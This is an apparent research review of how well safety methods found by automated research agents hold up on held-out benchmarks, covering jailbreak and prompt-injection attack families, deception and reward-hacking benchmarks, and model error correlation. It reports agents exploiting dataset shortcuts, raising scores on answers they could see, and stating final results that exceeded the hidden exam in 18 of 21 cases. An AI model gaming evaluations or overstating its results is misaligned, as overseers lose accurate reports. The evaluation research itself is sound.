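| Version 47 | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Version 85 (final) | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Built by engineers | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.40 ± 0.19 |

Both later versions beat the starting agent on every benchmark, so the search found real improvements. The evidence for progress after version 47 is weaker. The system accepted two more rewrites because they raised the private grade, but on the outside benchmarks only ALE-Bench shows a clear further gain. The forecasting result rests on one task with three runs per agent. These results come from one search, and two further searches also found improvements but kept only two and four rewrites.

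The researchers also checked whether the agents' gains held in a different setting. Each agent sped up small programs for graphics processors, guided by speed measurements of each program in isolation. The researchers then inserted the programs into the training code of three different models and counted how often a speedup measured in isolation did not bring the corresponding speedup in training. This happened in 55% of 38 cases for the starting agent and 32% for the final one. The difference is about nine cases, and the 38 cases are not all independent because the same program could appear in more than one training setup.

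One new feature of the final agent was a rule against lucky scores, which penalized each candidate program by its distance from the median of the top candidates. The rule didn't change the order of the candidates, so it never affected which program the agent chose. The system still kept it as part of a version with a higher grade. Even when a held-out score confirms that a whole agent is better, some of its parts may not work.

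### What separates large gaps from small ones

The table lists the main results. Only the FML-bench and Quran figures compare a program's development score with its test score. The others measure the benefit of a different choice, a different evaluation procedure or a new agent.

| Study | Comparison | Result | Unit | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toledo and colleagues | Submission chosen by test score, not validation score | 9 to 13 points | Medal rate | MLE-bench contests |
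| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | Hidden, fixed evaluation against self-reported evaluation | 13.0 points at 24 hours, 18.4 at 72 (15.0 and 19.7 from their table) | Percentile rank | 30 contests, 3 runs each |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | Program chosen by test score, not on the selection set | About 4 points | Percentile rank | 30 contests, 3 runs each |
| Zou and colleagues | Validation against test improvement, ignoring direction | 0.025 to 0.045 | Fraction of the metric's range | 18 tasks, 6 agents, 3 runs each |
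| *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* | Test error minus development error | 0.052 (Claude Code), 0.231 (Codex) | Sum of three error rates | 107 test recordings, 3 runs per agent |
| Srikanth and colleagues | Final agent against starting agent on FML-bench | 4.9 points | Percentage of the metric's range | 18 tasks, 3 runs each |
| Huang and Xiao | Best saved version against the delivered one | 0.05, or 0.01 with separate seeds for choosing and scoring | Game score for success and speed | 100 sessions, 80 seeds |

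The 18.4 points for AIRA2 and the 0.045 for OpenEvolve cannot be compared directly, because percentile rank depends on how close together the other contestants are. Half a point of accuracy can move a submission past hundreds of entries in a crowded contest but may change nothing in a small one. Medals add a threshold, so a program that climbs from the 5th to the 55th percentile may gain no medal.

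Within individual studies, the way agents obtain their scores makes a large difference. AIRA2's advantage over self-reported evaluation was already 16.5 points after three hours, so unreliable scores did damage even in a short search. But Huang and Xiao compared 527 of agents' own measurements with the hidden exam and found no consistent bias. The agents' final claims were less reliable, and exceeded the exam result in 18 of 21 cases. One likely reason is that agents had stopped collecting new evidence. In 65 of the 91 dungeon game sessions that agents ended themselves, the last check of the delivered program used no new seeds.

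An agent that can see the answers can fail in a different way, by raising its score without improving the method at all. In the first Quran experiment, Codex's error was 0.007 on recordings whose answers it could see. In the second, where it could not see the answers, its mean error on new recordings was 0.085 for verse matching alone. The two errors come from different programs, so the difference between them is not a held-out gap, but it indicates how misleading the first score could have been. By contrast, Bertran and colleagues' agents, which could not open the validation files in ordinary searches, had gaps of at most 1.9 points on classification tasks.

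Test size also matters. Bertran and colleagues mostly used test sets of thousands of examples, whereas two recordings determined a third of the Quran score. An average over many items can still hide a component that depends on very few. Safety benchmarks with a few hundred items split across several categories have the same weakness.

Longer searches can still improve programs. With hidden, fixed evaluation, AIRA2 gained another 4.2 percentile points between 24 and 72 hours. But a longer search reduces the value of further scores on the same material. Huang and Xiao tracked which exam seeds each new version won for the first time. Early in a session, 13% to 90% of newly won seeds were first-time wins, depending on the model and game. In the final third, almost none were, and agents were mostly regaining seeds that an earlier version had won and then lost.

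Fresh validation material can make the later part of a search more useful. When Huang and Xiao replaced the agents' validation seeds partway through a session and changed nothing else, the delivered programs' success rate on the exam rose by 12.4 points. The rate rose in all nine completed pairs of sessions, but three other pairs were never completed. If all three had gone the other way, the evidence would have been weaker, because chance alone would produce at least nine increases in twelve pairs about 7% of the time.

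## How far held-out material should lie from the development set

Huang and Xiao gave their agents fresh seeds, which were new instances of familiar games. Testing the programs on a different game would have been more demanding, but a failure would have been harder to interpret. The program might have overfitted the old game, or the new game might require something the old one didn't. When held-out material is close to the development set, a success is harder to interpret, because a trick that works on one will probably work on the other.

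The table lists the main kinds of held-out material, roughly from the closest to the most distant.

| Held-out material | Failure it can expose | What else could explain a drop |
|---|---|---|
| New items from the same source | Memorized items, lucky scores | Sampling error |
| New dataset for the same behavior | Reliance on one source's wording or labels | Harder items, or a different definition of the behavior |
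| New format, such as a conversation instead of one question | A fix that works in only one format | The model may handle the new format badly |
| Unseen attack family | A defense that only recognizes familiar attacks | The new attacks may be stronger against any defense |
| Another model of similar size | Fitting to one model's quirks | The method may need different training settings |
| Larger model | A method that only helps weak models | The larger model may have less of the fault to begin with |
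| Another task | A method tied to one subject | The task may lack something the method needs |
| Production system | Dependence on the research setup | Model, data and training code all change together |

The order is only approximate, because data and models can change separately. An unchanged score can also mislead. A small model that can't use tools may look safe against planted instructions because it can't carry them out. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing models that scored between 0.05 and 0.9 before training on every safety benchmark for the fault. This made a low score less likely to reflect missing ability and left room to improve.

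### When the shortcut is in both sets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much worse classifiers perform on prompts from a new source. The classifiers were probes trained to recognize malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity, using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. In standard cross-validation, where the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts, a probe ranked a random malicious prompt below a random harmless one 0.4% of the time. When Fomin trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out, the figure rose to 8.8%.

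One reason is that many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could classify their prompts correctly by recognizing the dataset. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. This can't be the only reason, because the gap in accuracy was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed both kinds of prompt.

Wen and colleagues planned for this problem in their weak-to-strong study by giving each of their three tasks a second test set from a different distribution. In the math and code tasks, the model had to judge whether a proposed solution was correct. The math task took its training problems from the large DAPO-Math-17K collection and its second test set from AIME, an American school competition. The code task used the easier problems in the TACO collection for training and the harder ones for the second test set.

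The agents still found shortcuts. In math, the most frequent answer to a problem was often the right one. In code, they worked out how to group solutions by the language model that had written them, and some groups contained more correct solutions than others. Methods based on these shortcuts also scored well on the second test sets, probably because the shortcuts depended on the collections of proposed solutions, which were similar even though the problems were different.

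On the code task, agents also wrote unit tests and ran the proposed programs to see which worked. This method would work on almost any dataset of programs, however different the problems were. But it uses neither the weak teacher nor the strong model's own knowledge, so its success is not evidence about weak-to-strong supervision.

A held-out set is distant enough only if it removes the feature that a shortcut would use. For math, an evaluator could choose problems so that the most common proposed answer is wrong on half of them. For code, the evaluator could use solutions from models that wrote none of the development solutions. This works only for shortcuts that someone has thought of, and Wen and colleagues say none of them predicted what their agents did. They recommend running the search on several datasets and subject areas and testing the results on new ones. They ran their own search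 on chat preferences partly because of the shortcuts in math and code.

### When the problem has changed

A method can fail on another task for reasons other than overfitting. The method that failed on code in Wen and colleagues' study relied heavily on the strong model's zero-shot predictions, the answers the model gives before any training on the task, and these were much less accurate on code than on math. The method might have done equally badly on code if a person had designed it without seeing any scores, so its failure is weak evidence that the agents had overfitted the chat data. The failure still matters to anyone who wants to use the method on code.

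An evaluator can partly separate the two explanations by writing down in advance what the method needs. For example, if it needs good zero-shot predictions, the evaluator can measure their accuracy on the new task before testing the method. The evaluator can also run an established method on the new task. If both methods do much worse on the new task than on the development task, the task is probably the cause. Wen and colleagues had results for such a comparison because they had tuned several earlier methods by hand on all three tasks.

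When they moved a method to a new task, they also allowed new settings, such as a different learning rate, but no new components. Allowing new settings is reasonable, since a good method can fail with a poor learning rate. However, if the evaluator picks the settings by their scores on the held-out task, that task has become a selection set.

Model size raises a similar problem. Wen and colleagues report that approaches based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones. A search on small models can therefore discard a method that would have worked at full scale, and testing the winning method on held-out material won't reveal this. The most distant test in the table, their trial of one method in Anthropic's production training, gave no clear gain. The trial changed too many things at once to show on its own whether overfitting played a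 part.

### The ten hidden benchmarks

Chen and colleagues sorted their hidden benchmarks by three kinds of generalization. "Scenario" means a separate part of a benchmark that the agents were already optimizing, "domain" means a different dataset, and "format" means a different form of task. The table lists the benchmarks for each fault, ordered roughly from the closest pair to the most distant.

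| Fault | Development benchmarks | Hidden benchmark | Label | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | MACHIAVELLI, other games | Scenario | The games |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | PrivaCI-Bench, cases under the EU's privacy law | Scenario | The regulation |
| Concealing uncertainty | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, a test of stated confidence, AbstentionBench | SciQ | Domain | The subject, now science |
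| Hallucination | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits | Domain | The dataset, and summaries to check |
| Deception | Three parts of MASK | DeceptionBench | Domain | The dataset and the incentive to deceive |
| Social bias | Reference letters, biographies, racial stereotypes | Scenes with two people | Format and domain | The type of text and the occupations |
| Sycophancy | Two parts of SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench | Domain | The dataset, and pressure over several turns |
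| Jailbreaks | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT | Domain | The attack family and the grader |
| Reward hacking | Tests that reveal how answers earn rewards, rubric tampering | MACHIAVELLI, reward against ethics | Domain | The dataset, and choices in a text adventure |
| Prompt injection | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust | InjecAgent | Domain and format | The dataset, and a model that uses tools |

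Some of the ten tests are much more demanding than others. For power seeking, the hidden games and the development games both come from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, so a method that depends on that benchmark's style could pass. Chen and colleagues explain that they split a benchmark when they could not find a separate one to hold out. However, the agents' score included a second power-seeking benchmark, InstrumentalEval, which made it harder to succeed by relying on MACHIAVELLI's style alone.

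The "domain" label covers both small and large changes. SciQ differs mainly in subject. The reward-hacking test replaces questions about how to earn a reward with a game in which a player can gain points by acting unethically. A model could learn to stop exploiting a grader and still make bad choices in the game, so a low score there might be weak evidence that the agents overfitted.

Developing a jailbreak method on HarmBench and then testing it on StrongREJECT changes both the attacks and the grader. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes HarmBench as classifying each attack as a success or a failure, while StrongREJECT also considers how specific and convincing the response is. If the method's score fell on StrongREJECT, either change could be responsible.

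How distant a hidden benchmark is also depends on how varied the development set is. All three deception benchmarks in the search came from MASK, so the hidden test was the first to use a second source. The jailbreak benchmarks in the search, by contrast, already covered three different attacks. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues gave agents only one prompt-injection benchmark to optimize. The winning method closed 71% of the headroom on that benchmark and 2% on a second, but made the model worse on a third (−12%). All three tested the same fault, and two of them would normally have been development benchmarks.

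The Petri audits lie further from the development set because they share no format or scenarios with any benchmark. But they can still include familiar attacks. The auditor's jailbreak instructions list role-play, hypothetical questions, false authority and obfuscation as possible framings, and the development benchmarks already included role-play.

### What makes an attack family new

An attack with a new name may use an old mechanism, and a family of jailbreaks that is new under one grouping can be familiar under another. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by their main mechanism, including impersonation and fictional scenarios, persuasion, and encoding. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) instead groups them by the weakness in training that they exploit. Attacks in the first class create a conflict between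 the model's aims of being helpful and being safe. Those in the second use a kind of input that the model can process but safety training did not cover. Those in the third exploit a lack of robustness to adversarial changes to the input, and the fourth class is for attacks that combine these.

Suppose the development set contains role-play attacks and the evaluator holds out persuasion. Persuasion is a new family in the seven-family scheme, but the scheme based on weaknesses would probably put both attacks under conflicting aims, so a model that has learned to put safety first could resist both. Encoded requests would be a more distant test because they are more likely to exploit gaps in what safety training covered. An evaluator can check a planned split against two groupings and prefer a family that is new in both.

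Maple and colleagues sort attacks into 17 mechanisms, grouped into eight categories and four families. They assign each attack only to its dominant mechanism, so the same attack cannot count on both sides of a split. They also separate the attack from the hazard, which is the harm the attacker asks for. Holding out all requests about weapons, for example, tests whether a defense extends to a new hazard, but the attacks may all be familiar. The researchers keep their choice of attacks secret, partly to limit overfitting.

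If the held-out family of attacks is encoding, the evaluator should also remove development attacks that combine encoding with another mechanism, such as role-play. Holding out a family isn't enough if the training and test data come from the same datasets. Fomin notes that TaskTracker, an earlier detector, was tested on held-out types of attack but on the same datasets it was trained on, so its score could still benefit from recognizing the dataset.

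Automated researchers write their own training data, so an agent that has never seen the held-out benchmark may still read about encoded requests and include some in its training set. This can be a legitimate way to make a model safer, but the test then no longer shows whether the method protects against unfamiliar attacks. Before calling an attack family unseen, the evaluator should search the winning method's training data for it. The model's original developer may also have trained it against the same attacks, which is harder to check.

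### The split in Adaptive Adversaries

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, hold out whole scenarios. A scenario gives the defending model a role and a task, lets the attacker control part of its input, and specifies what counts as a successful attack. In one scenario, the model reviews vendors, and the attacker controls one answer on a questionnaire and tries to get a particular vendor a high security score.

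Their benchmark has ten development scenarios, which cover areas such as medical records, legal information, investment advice, résumés and connected devices. Its 21 evaluation scenarios fall into five classes of threat. Eleven involve instructions hidden in outside material, six involve leaks of private data, two involve insecure output, one involves an unapproved software package, and one involves extracting the model's own instructions.

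In a competition in March and April 2026, participants wrote attacker and defender harnesses, the programs that build a model's prompts and interpret its answers. They fought 93,291 battles on the development scenarios. The organizers then ran 18,422 battles on the evaluation scenarios to score the harnesses. Every harness used the same model, gpt-oss-20b, so the competition tested whether a harness works in new scenarios but not whether it works with another model. Some themes, such as devices in the home, also appear in both sets of scenarios.

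In a separate experiment, Jain and colleagues replayed the exact inputs from 62 successful attacks to measure how much changing the model matters. The attacks succeeded again in 67.2% of trials on the model they had first beaten, but in only 11.8% on two other models. Success on a new model also depended on which model the attacks were developed against. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while those developed against Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

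If an evaluator moves a defense to a new model but keeps attacks that were developed against the old one, the new model may look much safer than it is. Letting the attacker adapt to the new model avoids this, but then the two tests use different attacks. *Claudini* (2026) applies the corresponding check to attack methods written by agents, scoring them on held-out targets and, where applicable, held-out models.

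### What makes a model independent

Two models with different names may share a base model, a developer or much of their training data. If they also share a weakness, a method that exploits it will pass on both, and the second result adds little. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

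On a larger leaderboard with 349 models, that rate was about 7 points higher for models from the same company and 8 points for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

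*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) converts such overlap into an effective number of models. If *k* models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The nine models in that study had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

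Choosing a held-out model from another family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared 15 models from five families on true-or-false claims, using probes to read each model's judgments. With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, from 9.8% within a family to 8.9% across families. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families.

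Their formula for this share explains why. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The formula applies to any two pass-or-fail results. Suppose an overfitted method has a 20% chance of passing on each of two held-out models. It passes on both 4% of the time if the results are independent, 8.2% of the time if their correlation is 0.26, and 9.8% if it is 0.36. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but stricter tests cut the chance of passing each one to 10%, the method passes both 4.2% of the time, so in this example a stricter test helps more than a less similar model. But these correlations come from judgments about claims, and the results of safety methods may be more or less correlated across models.

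For weak-to-strong methods, the similarity between teacher and student also matters. Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier research showing that weak-to-strong supervision works less well when the two models give similar outputs. Wen and colleagues used Qwen models for both teacher and student, so a held-out pair with a teacher from another developer would test whether a method depends on how the two models' errors overlap.

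An evaluator choosing a held-out model can start by excluding models that share a base model with the development model or learned from its outputs. Developers often don't disclose their training data, so the evaluator can also give the candidate and the development model the same questions and count how often they make the same mistakes.

### Why theory does not supply a distance

Domain-adaptation theory deals with classifiers trained in one setting and used in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) developed it in *A theory of learning from different domains*. In the version given by Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, the error in the new setting *T* is at most

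$$\text{measured error in } S+\text{sampling term}+d(S,T)+\lambda,$$

where *S* is the original setting. The distance *d* depends on how well a classifier of the chosen type can tell items from the two settings apart. It is 0 if no classifier can distinguish them and 2 if one can do so perfectly. The last term, λ, is the sum of the errors in both settings for the single classifier that minimizes that sum.

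When λ is large, no single rule works well in both settings, so the problem itself has changed. A shortcut that works in both settings has a low error in each, so it counts as a success under the theory even if it is useless for safety.

The bound does not give useful numerical estimates in practice. Estimating λ requires labels from the new setting, and an evaluator who has them can simply measure the error there. The sampling term is enormous for modern neural networks, and *d* is impractical to calculate except for simple classifiers. The distance also grows too quickly. If a classifier can tell two equally large sets apart with accuracy *a*, then *d* is at least 2(2*a* − 1). At 75% accuracy, *d* reaches 1, and the bound allows any error up to 100%. Fomin's classifier could identify the source of nearly every prompt, so the bound would be useless for those datasets, although the probes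 still ranked 91% of pairs correctly on datasets not used to train them.

Breitholtz and Johansson calculated four newer bounds on two image-recognition problems. All exceeded 100% until the researchers tightened them using part of the training data, after which some became informative. This required assuming that anything that can occur in the new setting could also have occurred in the old one, which an unseen attack family violates by design. No theorem can remove the need for assumptions altogether. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies which assumptions about the two settings are needed for learning to carry over.

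### Combining several distances

Without a usable measure of distance, an evaluator can test at several distances and change one thing at a time. For jailbreaks, this means scoring the trained model on new requests with both the old and the new attacks, and having both graders score all the responses. Suppose the method closes these shares of the headroom:

| | Development grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
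| Development attacks | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| New attacks | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The full table shows that the new attacks account for only 0.05 of the 0.25 drop and the new grader for 0.20. An evaluator who had only the first and last numbers might conclude that the method fails on unfamiliar attacks. The extra scores require no further training. With a new model, the evaluator can likewise run the development benchmarks before the hidden one to check whether the method still works at all on that model.

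It also helps to have more than one test at the same distance. For six of Fomin's datasets, leaving the whole dataset out of training lowered accuracy by between 1 and 25 points. An evaluator who held out only one of them could have found almost no problem or a severe one, depending on which dataset it was.

Testing usually takes the least work when the evaluator starts with material close to the development set and moves outward. If a method fails on new items from the development source, its original score does not generalize even to similar data, so the evaluator can skip retraining it on a larger model. If it passes there but fails on a new dataset, the evaluator can look for a shortcut in the original data before trying another task. Each additional test gives the method another chance to pass by luck, so the evaluator should report all of them, including those the method failed.

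## How well methods found by agents have transferred in safety research

Both Anthropic studies tested their agents' methods outside the setting in which the agents found them, and the results range from nearly full transfer to none. The weak-to-strong study, from April 2026, tested a few methods in settings very different from its development set. The study of ten faults, from August, ran many more tests, mostly in settings closer to its development set.

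### From chat preferences to math and code

In the April study, Wen and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, both from the Qwen family. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods by hand and reached a PGR of 0.23 on the chat task. After five more days, the nine agents reached 0.97, so their student was almost as accurate as one trained on true labels. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, a team of agents without these suggestions quickly settled on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human PGR.

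The 0.97 is a development score. The researchers also tested two of the methods in two new domains, math and code. The best method reached 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on math but made performance worse on code.

The math result is good evidence that the best method does not depend on details of the chat data. The agents received no math scores during this search, so they could not adapt the method to the shortcuts they had found in the math task in other runs. The code result is only half as good, but still double the best human-tuned method's result on the same task. This comparison is more useful than the drop from 0.97 to 0.47, because PGR depends on the gap between the teacher and the ceiling, which varies from task to task.

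The researchers could retune the methods' settings on the new tasks. If they chose the settings by their PGR on the test data, 0.94 and 0.47 are both somewhat too high. The effect is probably small. With ten equally good settings and noise of 0.05 in each PGR, the highest PGR would be about 0.08 too high, which could account for some of each result but not most of it.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

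Wen and colleagues also tried one method in Anthropic's production training, on data about which chatbot replies people find helpful. The method first asks the strong model, before any training, which of two replies is better, using several prompt templates and both orders of the replies, and records how strongly the model prefers one. It then estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples, and combines the evidence from both models into a probability for each label. The student trains on these probabilities, and its predictions help correct the labels for another round. On the chat task, this method had a PGR of 0.78.

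On Claude Sonnet 4, the best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. In its shorter account, Anthropic calls the method used in this trial the agents' most effective one, but according to the technical report it was the one with a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show how the method with a PGR of 0.97 would do in production.

The researchers blame the strong model's initial preferences, which were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. They suspect their way of asking for the preferences was too crude, since the model could answer only with a single letter. Letting it reason first might have worked better. The other method's failure on code has a similar explanation, because that method also relied on the strong model's untrained judgments. One cause that fits both failures is more credible than two separate ones, although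 the researchers proposed it after seeing the results.

Other explanations fit the Sonnet 4 result equally well:

- The score of 0.78 may owe something to luck and to adaptation during the search, in which case the method was never that good.
- The method may suit a very weak teacher. If the production labels contained fewer of the errors it corrects, it had less to do.
- The test may have been too small. If perfect labels would have added only 1 point, a gain of 0.5 is half of what was possible. If they would have added 10 points, it is almost nothing.

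Two more runs would narrow down the possible explanations, one training Claude Sonnet 4 on the original chat data and the other training the Qwen student on the production data. If the method worked in only one of these runs, the result would indicate whether the model or the data was responsible. Running an established method in the same setting would show whether any method could have produced a clear gain there.

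### Ten faults and ten hidden benchmarks

Chen and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the April study, followed its advice to search on several datasets at once for each of their ten faults. The table lists the share of safety headroom that the winning method closed on the development benchmarks, the model used in the search, and the larger model used afterwards.

| Fault | Headroom closed in development | Model in the search | Larger model | Size ratio |
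|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B | 2 |
| Deception | 82% | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 4.5 |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B | 2 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Phi-4-mini | Olmo-3-7B | 1.8 |
| Social bias | 60% | Olmo-3-7B | Phi-4 (14B) | 2 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Phi-4-mini | Phi-4 (14B) | 3.7 |
| Power seeking | 41% | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-4 (14B) | 4.7 |
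| Hallucination | 40% | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Olmo-3-7B | Phi-4 (14B) | 2 |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B | 2 |

The average is 59%, but each figure is the best result from a search over 44 to 221 methods. Each is also a geometric mean, which can hide large differences between benchmarks. The best sycophancy method closed 68% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33% on another, which implies that it closed less than 10% on the third.

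On the hidden benchmarks, the leaderboard's top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. If training had no effect on these scores, this would happen by chance about once in a thousand studies, so the direction of the result is convincing. The size of the gains is harder to judge, because a count of wins doesn't measure it and Chen and colleagues plot the hidden scores as bars without printing their values.

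The researchers then tested one method per fault on a larger model, choosing whichever of the leading methods had scored highest on the hidden benchmark. The gain on that benchmark persisted for all ten faults. In six cases the larger model came from the same developer as the original, so the two probably shared training data and weaknesses. The other four cases (jailbreaks, social bias, power seeking and concealing uncertainty) are stronger evidence, because the method also had to work on another developer's model.

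Selecting methods by their scores on the hidden benchmarks slightly inflates those scores. With three equally good finalists and 200 test items, the chosen method's score would on average be at most about 3 points too high on the original model, and probably less on a new one. A more important limit is that the largest model in these tests had 14 billion parameters. The Sonnet 4 trial shows that a method can work on small models and still bring no clear gain in production.

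### How large the gains were

Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit the selected methods in conversations of one, three and five turns, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge. The trained model was safer than the untrained one for almost every combination of fault and conversation length. For the larger models, the trained version was always at least as safe as the untrained one.

For two faults, the paper gives the grades from the three-turn audits, on Petri's scale from 1 (safest) to 10. Training lowered the grade for prompt injection from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the distance to the safest grade, and the grade for deception from 7.5 to 5.7, which is 28%. On the development benchmarks, the winning methods had closed 79% of the headroom for prompt injection and 82% for deception. Benchmark scores and a judge's grades are on different scales, so the difference between 82% and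 28% is not a held-out gap. Still, the audits do not support the conclusion that the agents fixed both faults about equally well, which the development scores alone would have suggested.

All ten reported methods also lowered the score on IFEval, the instruction-following test in the capability gate. For five of the faults, the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The reward-hacking method also lost 10 points on grade-school mathematics. Each drop was within its confidence interval, so the gate allowed it. With 200 prompts per test, the gate reliably catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. But a drop for all ten methods is as unlikely to be chance as a gain for all ten on the hidden benchmarks. Anthropic's August summary of the study says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The paper's later version says that they largely preserved capabilities, which fits the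 evidence better.

Anthropic also compares the agents with human researchers. On deception, the agents' searches closed an average of 85% of the headroom over several runs, while six human ideas closed an average of 20%. The 85% average indicates that the search is repeatable for this fault, at least on the development benchmarks. The comparison with humans uses the same benchmarks, so it does not show that the agents' methods transfer better. The human researchers received no scores while they worked, so they could not tune their ideas to the benchmarks, and the ideas' performance might drop less on new data. The April study provides a stronger comparison because it includes human-tuned results on math and code.

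### Searching on a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues repeated two of their searches with a single development benchmark to test whether several are necessary. In the prompt injection search, a team of agents received scores only on Open-Prompt-Injection. The researchers then retrained the winning method from its code and scored it on all the benchmarks, including two from Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks from an online game.

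| Benchmark | Role in the main search | Headroom closed by the single-benchmark winner |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection | Development | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | Development | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | Development | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | Hidden | 69.4% |

Chen and colleagues discuss only the first three results in their text and conclude that the method is specific to the surface of one benchmark. The fourth result, which appears as a label in their chart, complicates that conclusion because it shows that the method carries over to some other attacks. The method failed on both parts of Tensor Trust, but on InjecAgent, whose attacks target a model that uses tools, it worked almost as well as on the benchmark the agents had optimized for.

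Passing InjecAgent, the hidden test for prompt injection, is weak evidence of general protection against such attacks. An evaluator who had held out only InjecAgent would have concluded that the single-benchmark method generalizes well, but the same method would have scored zero in the main search, where the agents also had to improve on both parts of Tensor Trust. The audit result of 2.1 is more persuasive.

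The jailbreak experiment was larger. Three teams of eight agents worked on Phi-4-mini, and each team received scores from a different benchmark. Together they proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453, of which 405 passed the checks on capability and on refusing harmless requests. The table shows the headroom closed by the median agent's best method on its team's benchmark.

| Benchmark optimized | Headroom closed on it | Average change on three unseen scores |
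|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% | Within 0.03 of zero |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% | Within 0.03 of zero |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% | Within 0.03 of zero |

The last column covers each team's overall winner and gives changes in the score itself, on a scale from 0 to 1, not in headroom. For each team, one of the three unseen scores rose and two fell. According to the caption in Chen and colleagues' web version, two of the three scores measure resistance to jailbreaks and the third is the share of harmless requests that the model answers. An average change near zero could therefore combine better safety with more refusals. But only one of the scores that fell can be the one for harmless requests, so each winner did worse on at least one unseen jailbreak benchmark.

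These experiments support using several development benchmarks, but they do not isolate the effect of variety. The top method in the main jailbreak search, which used three development benchmarks, did improve on StrongREJECT. But that search also scored each method on more test items, which reduced the role of luck in selecting the top method. To separate the two effects, one team could be given 600 items from a single benchmark and another team 200 items from each of three. Variety probably helps most when a method has to improve on every benchmark, as the geometric mean requires.

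Chen and colleagues recommend that agents optimize as many benchmarks as possible, because it is hard to predict which ones will lead to general improvements. But a benchmark used in development is no longer available for the final test, which matters most for faults with few public benchmarks. For power seeking and privacy violation, the researchers already had to split one benchmark between the search and the hidden test.

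### Whether higher-ranked methods were safer

The top-ranked method can pass a held-out test without being better than the methods ranked below it. To examine this, Chen and colleagues audited methods from four positions on the leaderboards for deception and prompt injection. They ranked only methods that had passed the capability gate and had a development score above zero. They then ran 100 three-turn Petri audits on each chosen method, with lower grades meaning safer behavior.

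| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For prompt injection, the middle method improved by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. For deception, the middle method had a slightly better grade than the winner. The uncertainty is large, however. For deception, the reported intervals are consistent with the winner being anywhere from about 0.7 points safer than the middle method to 1.1 points less safe.

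The researchers give three possible explanations. Once a method does reasonably well on the development benchmarks, further gains may no longer correspond to safer behavior in an audit. There may also be a limit to how safe a model with 2 billion parameters and half an hour of training can become. Or the audit grade may depend on the logarithm of the headroom closed. In that case, going from 40% to 80% raises the grade only as much as going from 10% to 20%, so steady progress appears to level off.

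A floor is plausible for prompt injection, where the winner's grade of 2.1 is close to the best possible. For deception, a grade of 5.7 leaves much more room for improvement, so any floor there would have to be a limit of this particular small model. The winner's curse is a fourth possible explanation.

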